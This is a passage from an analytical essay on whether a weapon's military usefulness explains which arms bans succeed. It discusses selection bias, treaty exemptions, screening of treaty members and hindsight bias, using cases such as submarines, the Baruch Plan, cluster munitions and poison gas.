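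The reply holds only if usefulness is what deterred the attempts. If campaigners instead passed over most of the useful weapons because the harm was hard to document, as with depleted uranium, making those weapons less useful would not have led to more attempts. The 18-point difference would then overstate the total effect of usefulness.

Even if military usefulness is the reason some weapons escape bans, it matters for policy whether it keeps talks from starting or makes them fail. If the obstacle is getting talks started, a determined sponsor could do a lot of good. If there had been 40 attempts to ban useful weapons instead of 4, and half had still succeeded, there would be 20 bans instead of 2. But the success rate might have been lower, because governments may have picked the four easiest cases.

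The least useful weapons are also missing from the record. Some are so useless that no state would bother to ban them. Carpenter named one in the title of a blog post about her article, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks in Battle* (2011). If the example included another 900 such weapons, the 20 bans on low-utility weapons would cover 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. That is the same rate as for the useful weapons, so the total effect of utility would seem to vanish.

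Few people would take that as a refutation, because states could ban the 900 useless weapons at any time. But it shows how much the rate of bans per weapon depends on which weapons are counted. It also suggests that bans may be rare for weapons too feeble to worry anyone, more common for those that do enough harm to attract a campaign, and rare again for those that armies refuse to give up.

### How selection can hide the law

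Selection can also make utility look less important than it is. Suppose that the outcome of talks depends on the weapon's utility and on political will, meaning how much governments want an agreement for other reasons, such as public pressure or the cost of an arms race. Again with invented numbers, the chances of success are:

| | Strong will | Weak will |
|---|---|---|
| Low utility | 90% | 40% |
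| High utility | 50% | 0% |

High utility lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points whether political will is strong or weak, so the causal version of the utility law is true in this example.

Now suppose governments can see which talks are hopeless, so nobody tries to ban a highly useful weapon when political will is weak. The other three combinations of utility and will are equally common. Attempts to ban low-utility weapons then succeed (90 + 40) / 2 = 65% of the time. Attempts to ban high-utility weapons all have strong will behind them, so they succeed 50% of the time. The gap in the record is 15 points, well under half the true gap.

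Among weapons that reach negotiation, the gap in ban rates between useful and less useful ones shrinks because talks over a useful weapon start only when something else strongly favours them, which also helps them succeed. Similarly, a restaurant on a bad street survives only if its food is good, so in a survey of restaurants that are still open, location may appear to hardly matter.

A different mix of attempts would hide the effect completely. If four in five attempts on low-utility weapons had only weak political support, their success rate would be 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%, the same as for useful weapons. High utility would still lower the chance of success by 40 percentage points between attempts with equal support, but a researcher who saw only the equal overall rates, as in the first example, might conclude that utility stops mattering once talks begin. Equal success rates among attempts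 are therefore weak evidence against the utility law unless the attempts had similar political support.

A researcher can correct for this by comparing attempts with equally strong political will. Among those, the success rates are 90% and 50%, which is the true gap. But the researcher would have to measure political will from what governments said and did before the talks, and might be tempted to infer it from whether they signed.

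### The submarine proposals

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain wanted to abolish the submarine, even though it had the largest submarine fleet in the world. Lord Lee, who headed the Admiralty, offered to scrap all 80,000 tons of it if the other powers did the same. Salmond (1922), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report as New Zealand's delegate, records the British as saying that in the First World War an average of only nine or ten German submarines had operated near the British coast at any one time, but Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to deal with them. Britain therefore stood to gain far more from the removal of other navies' submarines than it would lose by giving up its own.

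The other four naval powers disagreed, and Douglas reports their reasons. The French delegate, Albert Sarraut, called the submarine an excellent defensive weapon for a country with few battleships, and France had just accepted a low limit on its own. Italy wanted submarines to protect the sea routes it depended on, and added that five navies could not settle a question that concerned so many others. Japan said submarines were cheap and effective for an island nation. The Americans thought they might need submarines to hold their Pacific islands against Japan. Hughes ended the debate because he saw no chance of agreement.

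Attempts to cap submarine numbers also failed. According to Hansard's *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*, a minister's answer in the British Parliament, the United States first proposed 90,000 tons each for itself and Britain, then came down to 60,000 after the British plea for abolition, but the powers agreed on neither figure. This failure also hindered limits on other ships, since Britain, Salmond writes, now refused any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and other craft it might need against submarines.

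This is fairly direct evidence that a weapon's usefulness can make an attempt to ban it fail. The governments that refused gave military reasons at the time, and the American navy's internal papers contain the same reasons as the public speeches. But in those papers, Captain H. H. Bemis of the navy's submarine section opposed abolition "chiefly on account of the impossibility" of achieving it, and thought a treaty would be worthless once a nation's life was at stake. Such distrust could also prevent a ban on a much less useful weapon.

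The submarine's utility also varied by country and by year, so a single rating would hide reversals in national positions. The United States had favoured abolishing it at the Paris peace conference, three years before the Washington conference. By 1921 its planners saw Japan as the most likely enemy, and it opposed abolition. At the London naval conference of 1930 it favoured abolition again, with Britain's support. theleansubmariner's *1930* (2022) reports that Italy would now accept abolition if everyone else did, but that France refused, calling the submarine a defensive weapon that naval powers could not do without.

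Lee proposed abolition even though, according to Douglas, he hardly expected to win over every power. This does not fit the assumption that governments avoid hopeless talks. Before raising the matter, Lee had told Roosevelt that a defeat would not make Britain leave the conference. The delegates had already gathered to discuss navies, so Britain had little to lose by making the proposal, and the British believed they would eventually get their way if they kept pressing for it. The Naval Submarine League notes that they still favoured abolition at the next naval conference six years later.

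Proposals like this change the numbers in the second example. If governments attempt the hopeless combination half as often as each of the others, attempts on useful weapons succeed 33% of the time, and the observed gap grows from 15 points to about 32. If they attempt it twice as often as each of the others, the success rate drops to 17% and the gap reaches 48 points, which is larger than the true effect. States that keep proposing bans on weapons they fear can therefore make the utility law look stronger than it is.

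### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed to put all atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment.

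The Soviet Union answered within days with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and would work out the controls afterwards. The plan also kept the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and it never took effect. The first Soviet bomb test followed in August 1949.

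The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted atomic weapons abolished, and historians still argue about whether either expected the other to accept its terms. The American plan would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb during the transition, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage and never lost the knowledge of how to make them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The order of steps mattered because the bomb was so useful that even a short period as the only nuclear power might be decisive. But better inspection, or agreement on the veto, might have narrowed the dispute without making the bomb any less useful.

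The plan is also evidence against the idea that usefulness deters attempts. The General Assembly set up the commission in its first resolution, in January 1946, because the bomb was so destructive. The same power that made the bomb valuable frightened governments into negotiating. In the first example, attempts on highly useful weapons are a tenth as common as attempts on the others. That ratio may be wrong for weapons that also frighten the governments that own them.

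Neither failure is much evidence about whether utility matters once talks begin. If attempts to ban useful weapons had an even chance of success, as in the first example, two independent attempts would both fail one time in four. In the second example, the result depends on political will. The submarine ban seems to have had weak will behind it, since four of the five powers opposed it from the start. The Baruch Plan is harder to classify. The near-unanimous vote suggests strong will, but the Soviet vote was the one that mattered, and Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. That order is better evidence of weak will than the plan's failure, because it came before the talks.

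## How do drafting and signature affect the pattern?

When governments draft a treaty, they can exempt the versions of a weapon they value most, and states that value the weapon as a whole can then decline to join. In both cases, the weapons that members give up will look less useful than the ones first proposed for a ban.

### The cluster munitions definition

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In February 2007 a conference in Oslo began the talks that led to the 2008 treaty. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the governments there pledged to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". This wording allowed them to argue later that some types did not cause unacceptable harm.

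The final text, which the Parliament of Australia has published, defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. It then exempts any munition with all five of these features:

- It holds fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and attack a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it has not gone off.
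- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

*Cluster munitions*, a teaching text from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, explains that the negotiators wanted to ban every type of cluster munition that posed a humanitarian problem but allow sensor-fused munitions. These carry a few submunitions that use infrared sensors to find vehicles.

Australia was buying such a weapon at the time. The SMArt 155 is a German-made artillery shell that releases two sensor-fused projectiles over tanks. Scoop's *Defence Purchases New Anti-tank Artillery Round* reports the Department of Defence's announcement that the shell would replace an ageing laser-guided one. When Australian legislators considered a 2006 bill for a national ban, the department objected that the bill's definitions were too broad, according to the main findings of an inquiry by the Parliament of Australia. The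 inquiry's papers also describe the "advanced" submunitions that the department wanted to keep. Each shell held fewer than ten, sometimes only two, and they found their own targets and destroyed or disarmed themselves if they found none. Apart from the weight limit, this description is close to the exemption the treaty later adopted.

Sight Magazine, an Australian publication, reports that the department got all three of the loopholes it sought in the treaty. One let Australia keep its SMArt 155 shells. Another let Australian troops assist American forces that use cluster munitions, as long as the Australians did not use the weapons themselves. According to *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, a country profile by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research arm of the campaigns for the landmine and cluster munition treaties, Australian soldiers in a joint operation may call for fire support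 knowing that an ally may answer with cluster munitions, but they may not specifically request cluster munitions when the choice is theirs alone. Campaigners say that this breaks the treaty's ban on assisting others, but Australia disagrees. On Australia's reading, it gives up less by signing, because it can still benefit from cluster munitions when fighting beside the United States.

Governments did not get every exemption they wanted. According to *Ambiguity on Cluster Bombs Draws Flak* (de Tarczynski, 2007), Australia was among a small group of countries that in August 2007 wanted the ban to exempt munitions with a self-destruct mechanism. The final text exempts such munitions only if they have four other features. France's F.1 "Ogre" shell had self-destructing submunitions, but the 63 it carried were too many and, at 244 grams each, too light to qualify. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009),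 a history of the treaty, records that France withdrew the shell from service in connection with signing. The American CBU-97, a sensor-fused bomb, also falls under the ban because it does not meet all five conditions.

Some of the munitions that remain banned are quite useful in war. *The Case for Cluster Munitions*, an article published by the Australian Army's research centre during the war in Ukraine, cites an American study of artillery in Vietnam, which found that killing one enemy soldier took 13.6 ordinary shells but only 1.7 shells of an early cluster type. The article also calls the limits on the number and weight of submunitions arbitrary, since a warhead with two guided submunitions of exactly four kilograms each is illegal while one with nine of 4.01 kilograms each is allowed. It goes too far in claiming that the number of submunitions has no bearing on how many duds are left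 behind. If 5% fail, a shell with 88 submunitions leaves more than four duds on average, and a shell with nine leaves fewer than one.

### Anti-vehicle mines and lasers

The 1997 mine treaty covers only anti-personnel mines, which are designed to go off when a person is present, comes near or touches them. It leaves out mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even if they have anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it. Armies had long laid anti-personnel mines around anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them by hand. An army that gives up anti-personnel mines can therefore still lay anti-tank mines and protect them with anti-handling devices.

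The cluster munitions treaty does not apply to mines, and the mine ban treaty covers only anti-personnel mines. A rocket that scatters anti-vehicle mines is therefore outside both, although it spreads explosives over a wide area, as cluster munitions do.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, before any army had used them in battle, and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned alongside them. Many governments dismissed the weapons as science fiction until early 1995, when two types that could be used against people were advertised for sale. That year the US Department of Defense cancelled its research programme and backed negotiations, but it insisted that the ban cover only deliberate blinding, not accidental injuries from lasers built for other purposes.

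The resulting protocol forbids laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. It does not forbid blinding as a side effect of the lawful use of other lasers, including those aimed at an enemy's optical equipment. Armies kept their laser range-finders, the lasers that guide weapons, and the dazzlers that Crootof discusses. A historian would therefore have to rate military lasers as a whole very useful, but would find little value in the banned kind alone.

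In these two cases the treaties left out things that campaigners had mostly not set out to ban, such as range-finders. The submunition exemption is better evidence of bargaining, because the Australian government asked for it during the talks with a particular weapon in mind.

### Ten variants of one weapon

An invented example shows how exemptions change the record. Suppose a weapon comes in ten variants, and army planners rate the military value of three at 10 points each and the other seven at 1 point each. Campaigners propose to ban all ten. Negotiators exempt the three valuable ones, and every state then gives up the other seven.

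The ten variants had an average military value of 3.7 points when the talks began, and the seven banned ones average 1. The ban therefore covers 70% of the variants but removes only 7 of the 37 points of military value, or 19%, and even less if the exempt variants can do the work of the banned ones. A historian who rates the weapon as defined in the final treaty will record a successful ban on something nearly useless, but would record a partly successful attempt to ban something fairly useful if they rated the original proposal.

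All ten outcomes come from one negotiation, so entering each variant as a separate case would not give ten independent tests. It would give seven bans, all on low-value variants, and three failures, all on high-value variants. If the negotiators had picked the three exemptions at random, the chance of picking exactly the three high-value variants would have been 1 in 120.

Defenders of the utility law can point out that negotiators exempted those three variants because they were useful, so the exemptions may reflect the law rather than a bias in the record. Each exemption is in effect a small failed ban, and the reason it failed is unusually clear. Australia, for example, asked for an exemption that fitted its new shell. A researcher who corrected for exemptions as if they were measurement error would discard some of the best evidence that usefulness matters.

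However, a government that asks for an exemption wants to keep a weapon, but might still have signed without the exemption. France gave up the Ogre when the definition did not exempt it, and Australia might have given up the SMArt 155. Negotiators may also have had humanitarian reasons for the exemption, since a sensor that finds a tank makes a shell both more useful and less likely to hit a house.

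Exemptions support the claim that states resist giving up the particular variants they value, but not the claim that talks over a useful kind of weapon are bound to fail. In the invented example, the talks began with a fairly useful weapon and produced a treaty that every state obeyed, and exemptions may have made that possible. It is a mistake to judge the weapon's usefulness only by what the treaty still banned after the bargaining, and then conclude that the talks succeeded because the weapon was of little use.

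A researcher can avoid this mistake by rating the weapon as the first serious proposal defined it. But that proposal may already leave room for the types that governments expect to keep, as the Oslo declaration did.

### Do treaties change behaviour or select members?

Even a ban with no exemptions can mislead if the states that join it never wanted the weapon. Political scientists use the term screening when a treaty attracts states that would have done what it requires anyway. If screening explained all of the members' compliance, the treaty would have changed nothing.

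In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states choose which treaties to sign partly by whether they will want to comply. High compliance may therefore mean only that the treaties require little beyond what members would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly obey the treaties they sign, with little need for enforcement, and who took this as a sign that treaties work.

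The best-known attempt to measure screening concerns international monetary rules rather than arms control. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict current account payments, which include payments for imports. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that countries bound by this promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that were not.

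Using Simmons's data, Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked how much of that gap was due to which countries sign. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, and non-signatories in 76%. But much of the change came before signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. The IMF generally urged countries to sign only once they had reduced or removed their restrictions, so a low level of restrictions was nearly a requirement for signing.

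Simmons had already controlled for measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF credit. Von Stein was concerned with differences that nobody had measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Her model can be simplified to two rules:

a country signs if *wγ* + *μ* > 0,

a country restricts payments if *xβ* + *ε* > 0.

Here *w* and *x* are the measured traits of a country, *γ* and *β* are their weights in the model, and *μ* and *ε* stand for everything unmeasured. If *μ* and *ε* are unrelated, the usual comparison between signatories and non-signatories is fair. If the unmeasured traits that make a government likely to sign also make it unlikely to restrict payments, the comparison's estimate of the treaty's effect includes the effect of those traits.

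Von Stein estimated the second rule separately for signatories and non-signatories, along with the correlation between *μ* and *ε* in each group. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which is strong evidence of screening, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could have been due to chance. She then calculated how likely an average non-signatory would be to restrict payments if it had signed and if it had not. The treaty lowered the chance that a country would bring back restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after it removed them, but had almost no effect after that. By her calculation, screening on unmeasured traits accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the usual method, depending on how long the country had gone without restrictions.

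### The reply from Simmons and Hopkins

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accept that treaties screen, and argue that a treaty that constrains its members should also screen, because breaking it harms a government and those that expect to break it will stay out. Governments that join may later face temptations they did not foresee. The treaty constrains them if they then try harder to comply than similar governments that never signed. Simmons and Hopkins also think some of the improvement before signature is an effect of the treaty, since a government may change its policies to prepare to join.

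They also criticized von Stein's statistics. Her method assumes that the unmeasured traits follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, which nobody can check. It also requires a trait that affects whether a country signs but is otherwise unconnected with restrictions, and she did not justify the ones she used. The most serious objection is to a variable marking the years after a country had signed. Only signatories could have this mark, so it predicted signature perfectly, and a model of this type cannot produce reliable estimates when it includes such a variable.

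Nor, in their view, had she shown that screening caused most of the drop. She had changed several features of Simmons's model at once, so Simmons and Hopkins changed them one at a time. Their results for countries one year past their last restriction were:

| Model | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simmons's model | 26 points |
| The same model with a different statistical curve (probit instead of logit) | 22 points |
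| Simmons's model with von Stein's way of handling time | 12 points |
| Von Stein's model without its correction for screening | 16 points |
| Von Stein's model with the correction | 13 points |

The correction for screening lowers the estimate by only about three points. Most of the drop comes from a technical choice about how to account for the time since a country last had restrictions. When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's full model, the margin of error ran from about −4 to 29 points, which includes both no effect and Simmons's original result.

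They preferred matching. For each signatory, they looked for a country that had not signed but had the same recent record of restrictions and was similar on other measures, including signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points.

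Matching cannot correct for unmeasured traits, which were von Stein's original concern. The matched countries also differed from signatories in general. In one matched set, 66% still had restrictions the year before signing, so more of them could lift restrictions afterwards. The exchange leaves the size of the treaty's effect uncertain. But the drop in restrictions before signature does not depend on von Stein's disputed model, and it shows why comparing members with non-members can mislead.

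### Who joined the weapons treaties

The IMF estimates do not apply directly to weapons. The IMF could discourage a country from signing until it was ready, but nobody vets members of the mine treaty this way. A state that gives up a weapon also has to worry that its rivals will keep theirs, and lifting currency restrictions carries no comparable military danger. Still, studies of weapons treaties face the same problem of separating a treaty's effect from the kind of state that joins it.

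Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 states have little use for a weapon and 20 value it highly. Without a treaty, 4 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 would use it over the next two decades. If the 80 sign a ban, the 20 refuse, and no state changes its behaviour, then 5% of members will use the weapon, compared with 60% of non-members. The ban will appear to work well, although it will not have prevented any use.

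Several members of the cluster munitions treaty had little to give up. Australia told the other members that it had never had a stockpile for operational use. It had tested its own design in the 1970s and early 1980s but never produced it. Germany says it never used cluster munitions and stopped making them in 2005, two years before the Oslo talks began. According to its Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor profile, it renounced all use on 29 May 2008, the day before it adopted the treaty. The end of production looks like screening. The renunciation is harder to classify because it came as the negotiations ended and could be the kind of early compliance that Simmons and Hopkins count as an effect of the treaty.

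France's withdrawal of the Ogre is better evidence of constraint, because the shell was in service and its withdrawal was connected with signing. Australia's record on anti-personnel mines is mixed evidence. It had stopped producing them in the early 1980s and stopped using them operationally in 1996, a year before it signed. But it still had 128,161 of them, which it destroyed in 1999, the year it ratified. The treaty may have made its decision to stop using mines much harder to reverse.

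Other members destroyed large stockpiles too. CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, a late-2010s analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that members of the mine treaty had destroyed more than 53 million mines and that members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 97% of their stockpiled munitions. So states that had the weapons also joined. But they may no longer have valued their stockpiles, which could have been left over from preparations for a war they no longer expected. Some members have since left the two treaties as they came to see more need for the weapons.

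The largest military powers mostly stayed out, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. CSIS counted 47 states that had cluster munitions and had not signed, and estimated that states outside the mine treaty might still hold 50 million mines. *The Case for Cluster Munitions* also notes a strong correlation between having stockpiles and refusing to sign. This supports the utility law for individual states, since those with the most to lose from a ban were less willing to accept it. The correlation is not proof, because states with stockpiles are also more likely to have dangerous neighbours, and may refuse to sign because they do not trust those neighbours to keep a promise.

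Treaties may also influence states that never join. By CSIS's count, 41 of the more than 50 states that once made landmines had stopped, as had 18 of the 34 that once made cluster munitions. A few of these states had not joined the treaties. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would end production of its sensor-fused weapon, although the United States had not signed the cluster munitions treaty. Screening cannot explain changes among non-members. Stigma from the treaties might explain them, but so might falling demand for the weapons.

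The members' good record is therefore weak evidence of what the United States, Russia or China would do under a ban, because those governments wanted to keep the weapons and most members had decided they could manage without them. If the holdouts had joined, violations would have been evidence that military value makes bans fail, and compliance would have been evidence that a ban can hold even among states that value the weapon. Because they stayed out, neither treaty shows how they would behave under a ban.

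## Is military utility judged after the outcome is known?

Suppose a historian calls poison gas useless because the great powers gave it up. Gas then counts as a useless weapon that states banned, which supports the utility law. If the great powers had kept gas, she would have called it useful, and it would have supported the law as a useful weapon that states refused to ban. No outcome could count against the law, so it would be true by definition and couldn't help forecast whether the next weapon will be banned.

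Governments know a good deal about their own weapons, so when they give one up, that is some evidence that they had little use for it. But this inference works only if usefulness largely decides which weapons states keep, which is the claim being tested. An analyst who relies on it uses the same fact twice, first to rate the weapon as having little use and then to confirm that only such weapons get banned.

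Few writers reason this bluntly. More often they look at how a weapon performed, find mixed evidence, and give more weight to whatever fits the outcome. This is outcome-dependent coding, in which knowing whether a weapon's ban held biases the rating of its utility to fit that outcome.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) reports the classic experiments.

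In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students then estimated the chances of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

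English-speaking students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who did not know the result and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, which used four events. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher chance if they believed it had happened, and the average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

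The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In a Hebrew-speaking class, this fact got an average rating of 4.3 from students who did not know the result, 5.8 from those who read that the British had won, and 4.1 from those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

Knowing the outcome can similarly influence historians of weapons. Because they know that most armies gave up gas, they may treat the failure of early gas attacks as evidence that gas was of little use, but dismiss the poor results of early aerial bombing as the temporary problems of a new weapon.

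Asking a researcher to rate a weapon "as people saw it at the time" may remove little of the bias. In his second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates still leaned towards it by 9.2 points on average, which was not reliably less than in the first experiment. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. The guesses of those who knew the outcome themselves leaned towards it by 8.7 points.

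Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider moderate. One of the failures, with 431 people in Brazil, found no difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, and none of these experiments involved rating a weapon.

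### Eight doubtful ratings out of twenty

An invented example shows how much rating weapons after the outcome is known could distort the evidence. Suppose states have made 20 attempts to ban weapons, 10 of which succeeded, and military utility had no effect on the results. Twelve of the weapons are easy to rate. Three of low utility and three of high utility are among the successes, and the same numbers are among the failures.

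The military utility of the other eight weapons is ambiguous. Four of them were banned and four were not, and a researcher who knows this rates the banned four as low in utility and the unbanned four as high.

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases, low utility | 3 | 3 |
| Clear cases, high utility | 3 | 3 |
| Ambiguous cases rated low | 4 | 0 |
| Ambiguous cases rated high | 0 | 4 |
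| All cases rated low | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Attempts to ban low-utility weapons now appear to have succeeded 70% of the time and attempts to ban high-utility weapons 30%, a gap of 40 percentage points that comes entirely from the ratings.

Collecting more cases would make the false pattern look more convincing, because Fisher's exact test accounts for chance but not for biased ratings. With 20 independent attempts, a split at least this favourable to the law would arise by chance about 9% of the time. With 40 attempts and the same share of ambiguous weapons, the figure falls to 1.3%.

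The example assumes that the outcome settles every ambiguous rating, but a milder bias would produce a smaller gap. Suppose knowing the outcome raises the chance of a rating that fits it from 50% to 61%, roughly the shift in Fischhoff's first experiment. The expected gap is then 40% × (61% − 39%), or about 9 points. The comparison is loose, because his students estimated the chances of events rather than rating weapons. But it suggests that unconscious hindsight alone would produce only a small gap, unless far more of the weapons were ambiguous. A large false gap would probably require researchers to infer a weapon's utility from its fate, as the historian did with gas.

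Researchers can check how much their results depend on the eight ambiguous cases. Leaving them all out gives a success rate of 50% for both kinds of weapon. Rating them all so that they count against the law gives a gap of 40 points in the opposite direction. Someone looking for counterexamples to the law has a motive to rate them this way, by describing every banned weapon as useful.

### Gas in the eyes of contemporaries

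Gas matters more than most cases because governments have tried to ban it for so long. In 1899 governments at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gases. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, so the delegates could not judge how well it worked. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not think it had much significance.

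Alfred Mahan, an American naval captain, opposed banning gas shells, arguing that nobody could yet show them to be inhumane. Watts quotes his remark that the charge of barbarism "has always been made against new weapons", which armies had eventually adopted anyway. Mahan was making a general point about new weapons and was not assessing how useful gas would be, but he plainly did not assume it would be useless.

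An assessment of gas's military usefulness during the First World War would have depended on the month in which it was made. Scharre and Lamberth recount that French troops tried tear gas grenades in August 1914 and gave them up as ineffective. In October the Germans fired 3,000 shells of chemical irritant at British troops, without effect. In January 1915 they fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians, but the gas liquefied in the cold. Then on 22 April, near Ypres in Belgium, they released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters. The chlorine killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and opened a gap in the line. The Germans failed to exploit the gap, partly because their soldiers were reluctant to walk into the gas.

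The two sides in the First World War fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. A historian can cite the low death toll as evidence that gas was useless, or the number of shells as evidence that it was useful, since armies short of ammunition would hardly have kept firing gas if they thought it did nothing. Neither figure is conclusive, because gas could hamper soldiers without killing them, and each side may have used it mainly because the other did.

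Military opinion of gas after the First World War was more favourable than the later bans might suggest. General Amos Fries, head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, called gas a weapon that "civilized nations should not hesitate to use". At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like other weapons and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Hughes, the American secretary of state, overruled them and obtained a complete ban on first use.

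Opinions from the time can be biased too. Fries ran an organisation whose future depended on gas. Price and Tannenwald describe how, between the wars, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare exaggerated the weapon's power in order to win tariffs and preserve the chemical warfare departments.

All the major powers had gas when the Second World War began, but they hardly used it in battle against one another. Their plans show what they thought it could do. If Germany invaded, Britain intended to attack the landing beaches with explosive bombs, which planners considered more effective there than gas, and to use gas on ports the Germans had captured, where the dockworkers had no protection. American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Japan.

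If each decision about gas is set beside what people thought beforehand, the law gets a mixed result:

| Decision | Judgement at the time | What states did | Fits the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague ban, 1899 | A ban would matter little | Most agreed to it | Yes |
| German use of gas, 1914–15 | Gas might break the stalemate, and France might get it first | Used gas | Yes |
| Washington ban, 1921–22 | Experts wanted to treat gas like other weapons | Signed a ban that never took effect | Weakly against |
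| British invasion plans | Useful at ports, less so on beaches | No invasion came | Cannot tell |
| American plans for Japan | Worth considering | Did not use gas | Perhaps against |

The Washington ban on gas warfare is weak evidence against the claim that only weapons of little military use get banned, because the delegates expected little from it. They knew it would not stop anyone from preparing to use gas.

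### The dispute over gas today

Price and Tannenwald reject the idea that gas became taboo because it was of little use. They point out that armed forces have rated it favourably many times. Their best example is the Pacific war, in which Japanese soldiers held out in caves and tunnels. They think gas would have been very effective there, yet the United States did not use it, even though it did not have to fear retaliation in kind. They made this judgement long after the war, about something nobody tried. But some American officers took the option seriously when planning for an invasion of Japan.

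The historian Bret Devereaux takes the opposite view in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay on his blog ACOUP. He argues that the best modern armies gain almost nothing from gas. They survive by hiding and win by moving fast, and gas clouds and contaminated roads hinder their own troops. Protection against gas is also cheap, at about $270 for a mask and $200 for a suit, but no suit will save a soldier from a one-ton bomb. He concludes that an army would do better to fire the same weight of high explosive.

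None of those arguments depends on the ban, but others in the essay do. Devereaux notes that the great powers are destroying their gas while refusing to give up mines and cluster munitions, and infers that they see no future use for gas. He also reasons that Stalin, with the German army close to Moscow, would have used gas if he had thought it would win the war. He concludes that, in general, states ban weapons only once those weapons are nearly useless. To the extent that he judged gas useless because states gave it up, gas cannot also be evidence for that conclusion.

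His claim can be tested, because he expects chemical warfare to return if someone develops an agent that defeats protective clothing. If such an agent appeared and the major armies still refrained from chemical warfare, that would count against his account.

Scharre and Lamberth rate gas in two different ways. They use it as their main example of a useful weapon that states have restrained. But to explain why armies used gas in the First World War and not in the Second, they say countries had learned it was not very useful. Both can be true, because a weapon may hamper the enemy and still bring no advantage once the enemy replies in kind. A researcher who needed one rating, though, could take either from the paper, and might choose the one that fitted the outcome.

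Specifying which armies are fighting resolves much of the dispute. The War Zone's *A down and dirty guide to the truths and myths* describes Iraq contaminating artillery positions in its war with Iran in the 1980s, as Germany had done in 1918. The gun crews had to stop and decontaminate or work slowly in protective gear. Devereaux accepts that gas helps weak armies against other weak armies, which lack masks, training and better weapons. That leaves Price and Tannenwald's Pacific case, in which a strong army that might have gained from gas did not use it.

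Hindsight can inflate judgments of a weapon's usefulness, even for weak armies. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* credits the Syrian government's gas attack of August 2013 with stopping a rebel advance and helping Assad to win. The essay appeared about nine years later, when Assad was still in power. If the rebels had taken Damascus that autumn, the same attack might be remembered as a futile atrocity.

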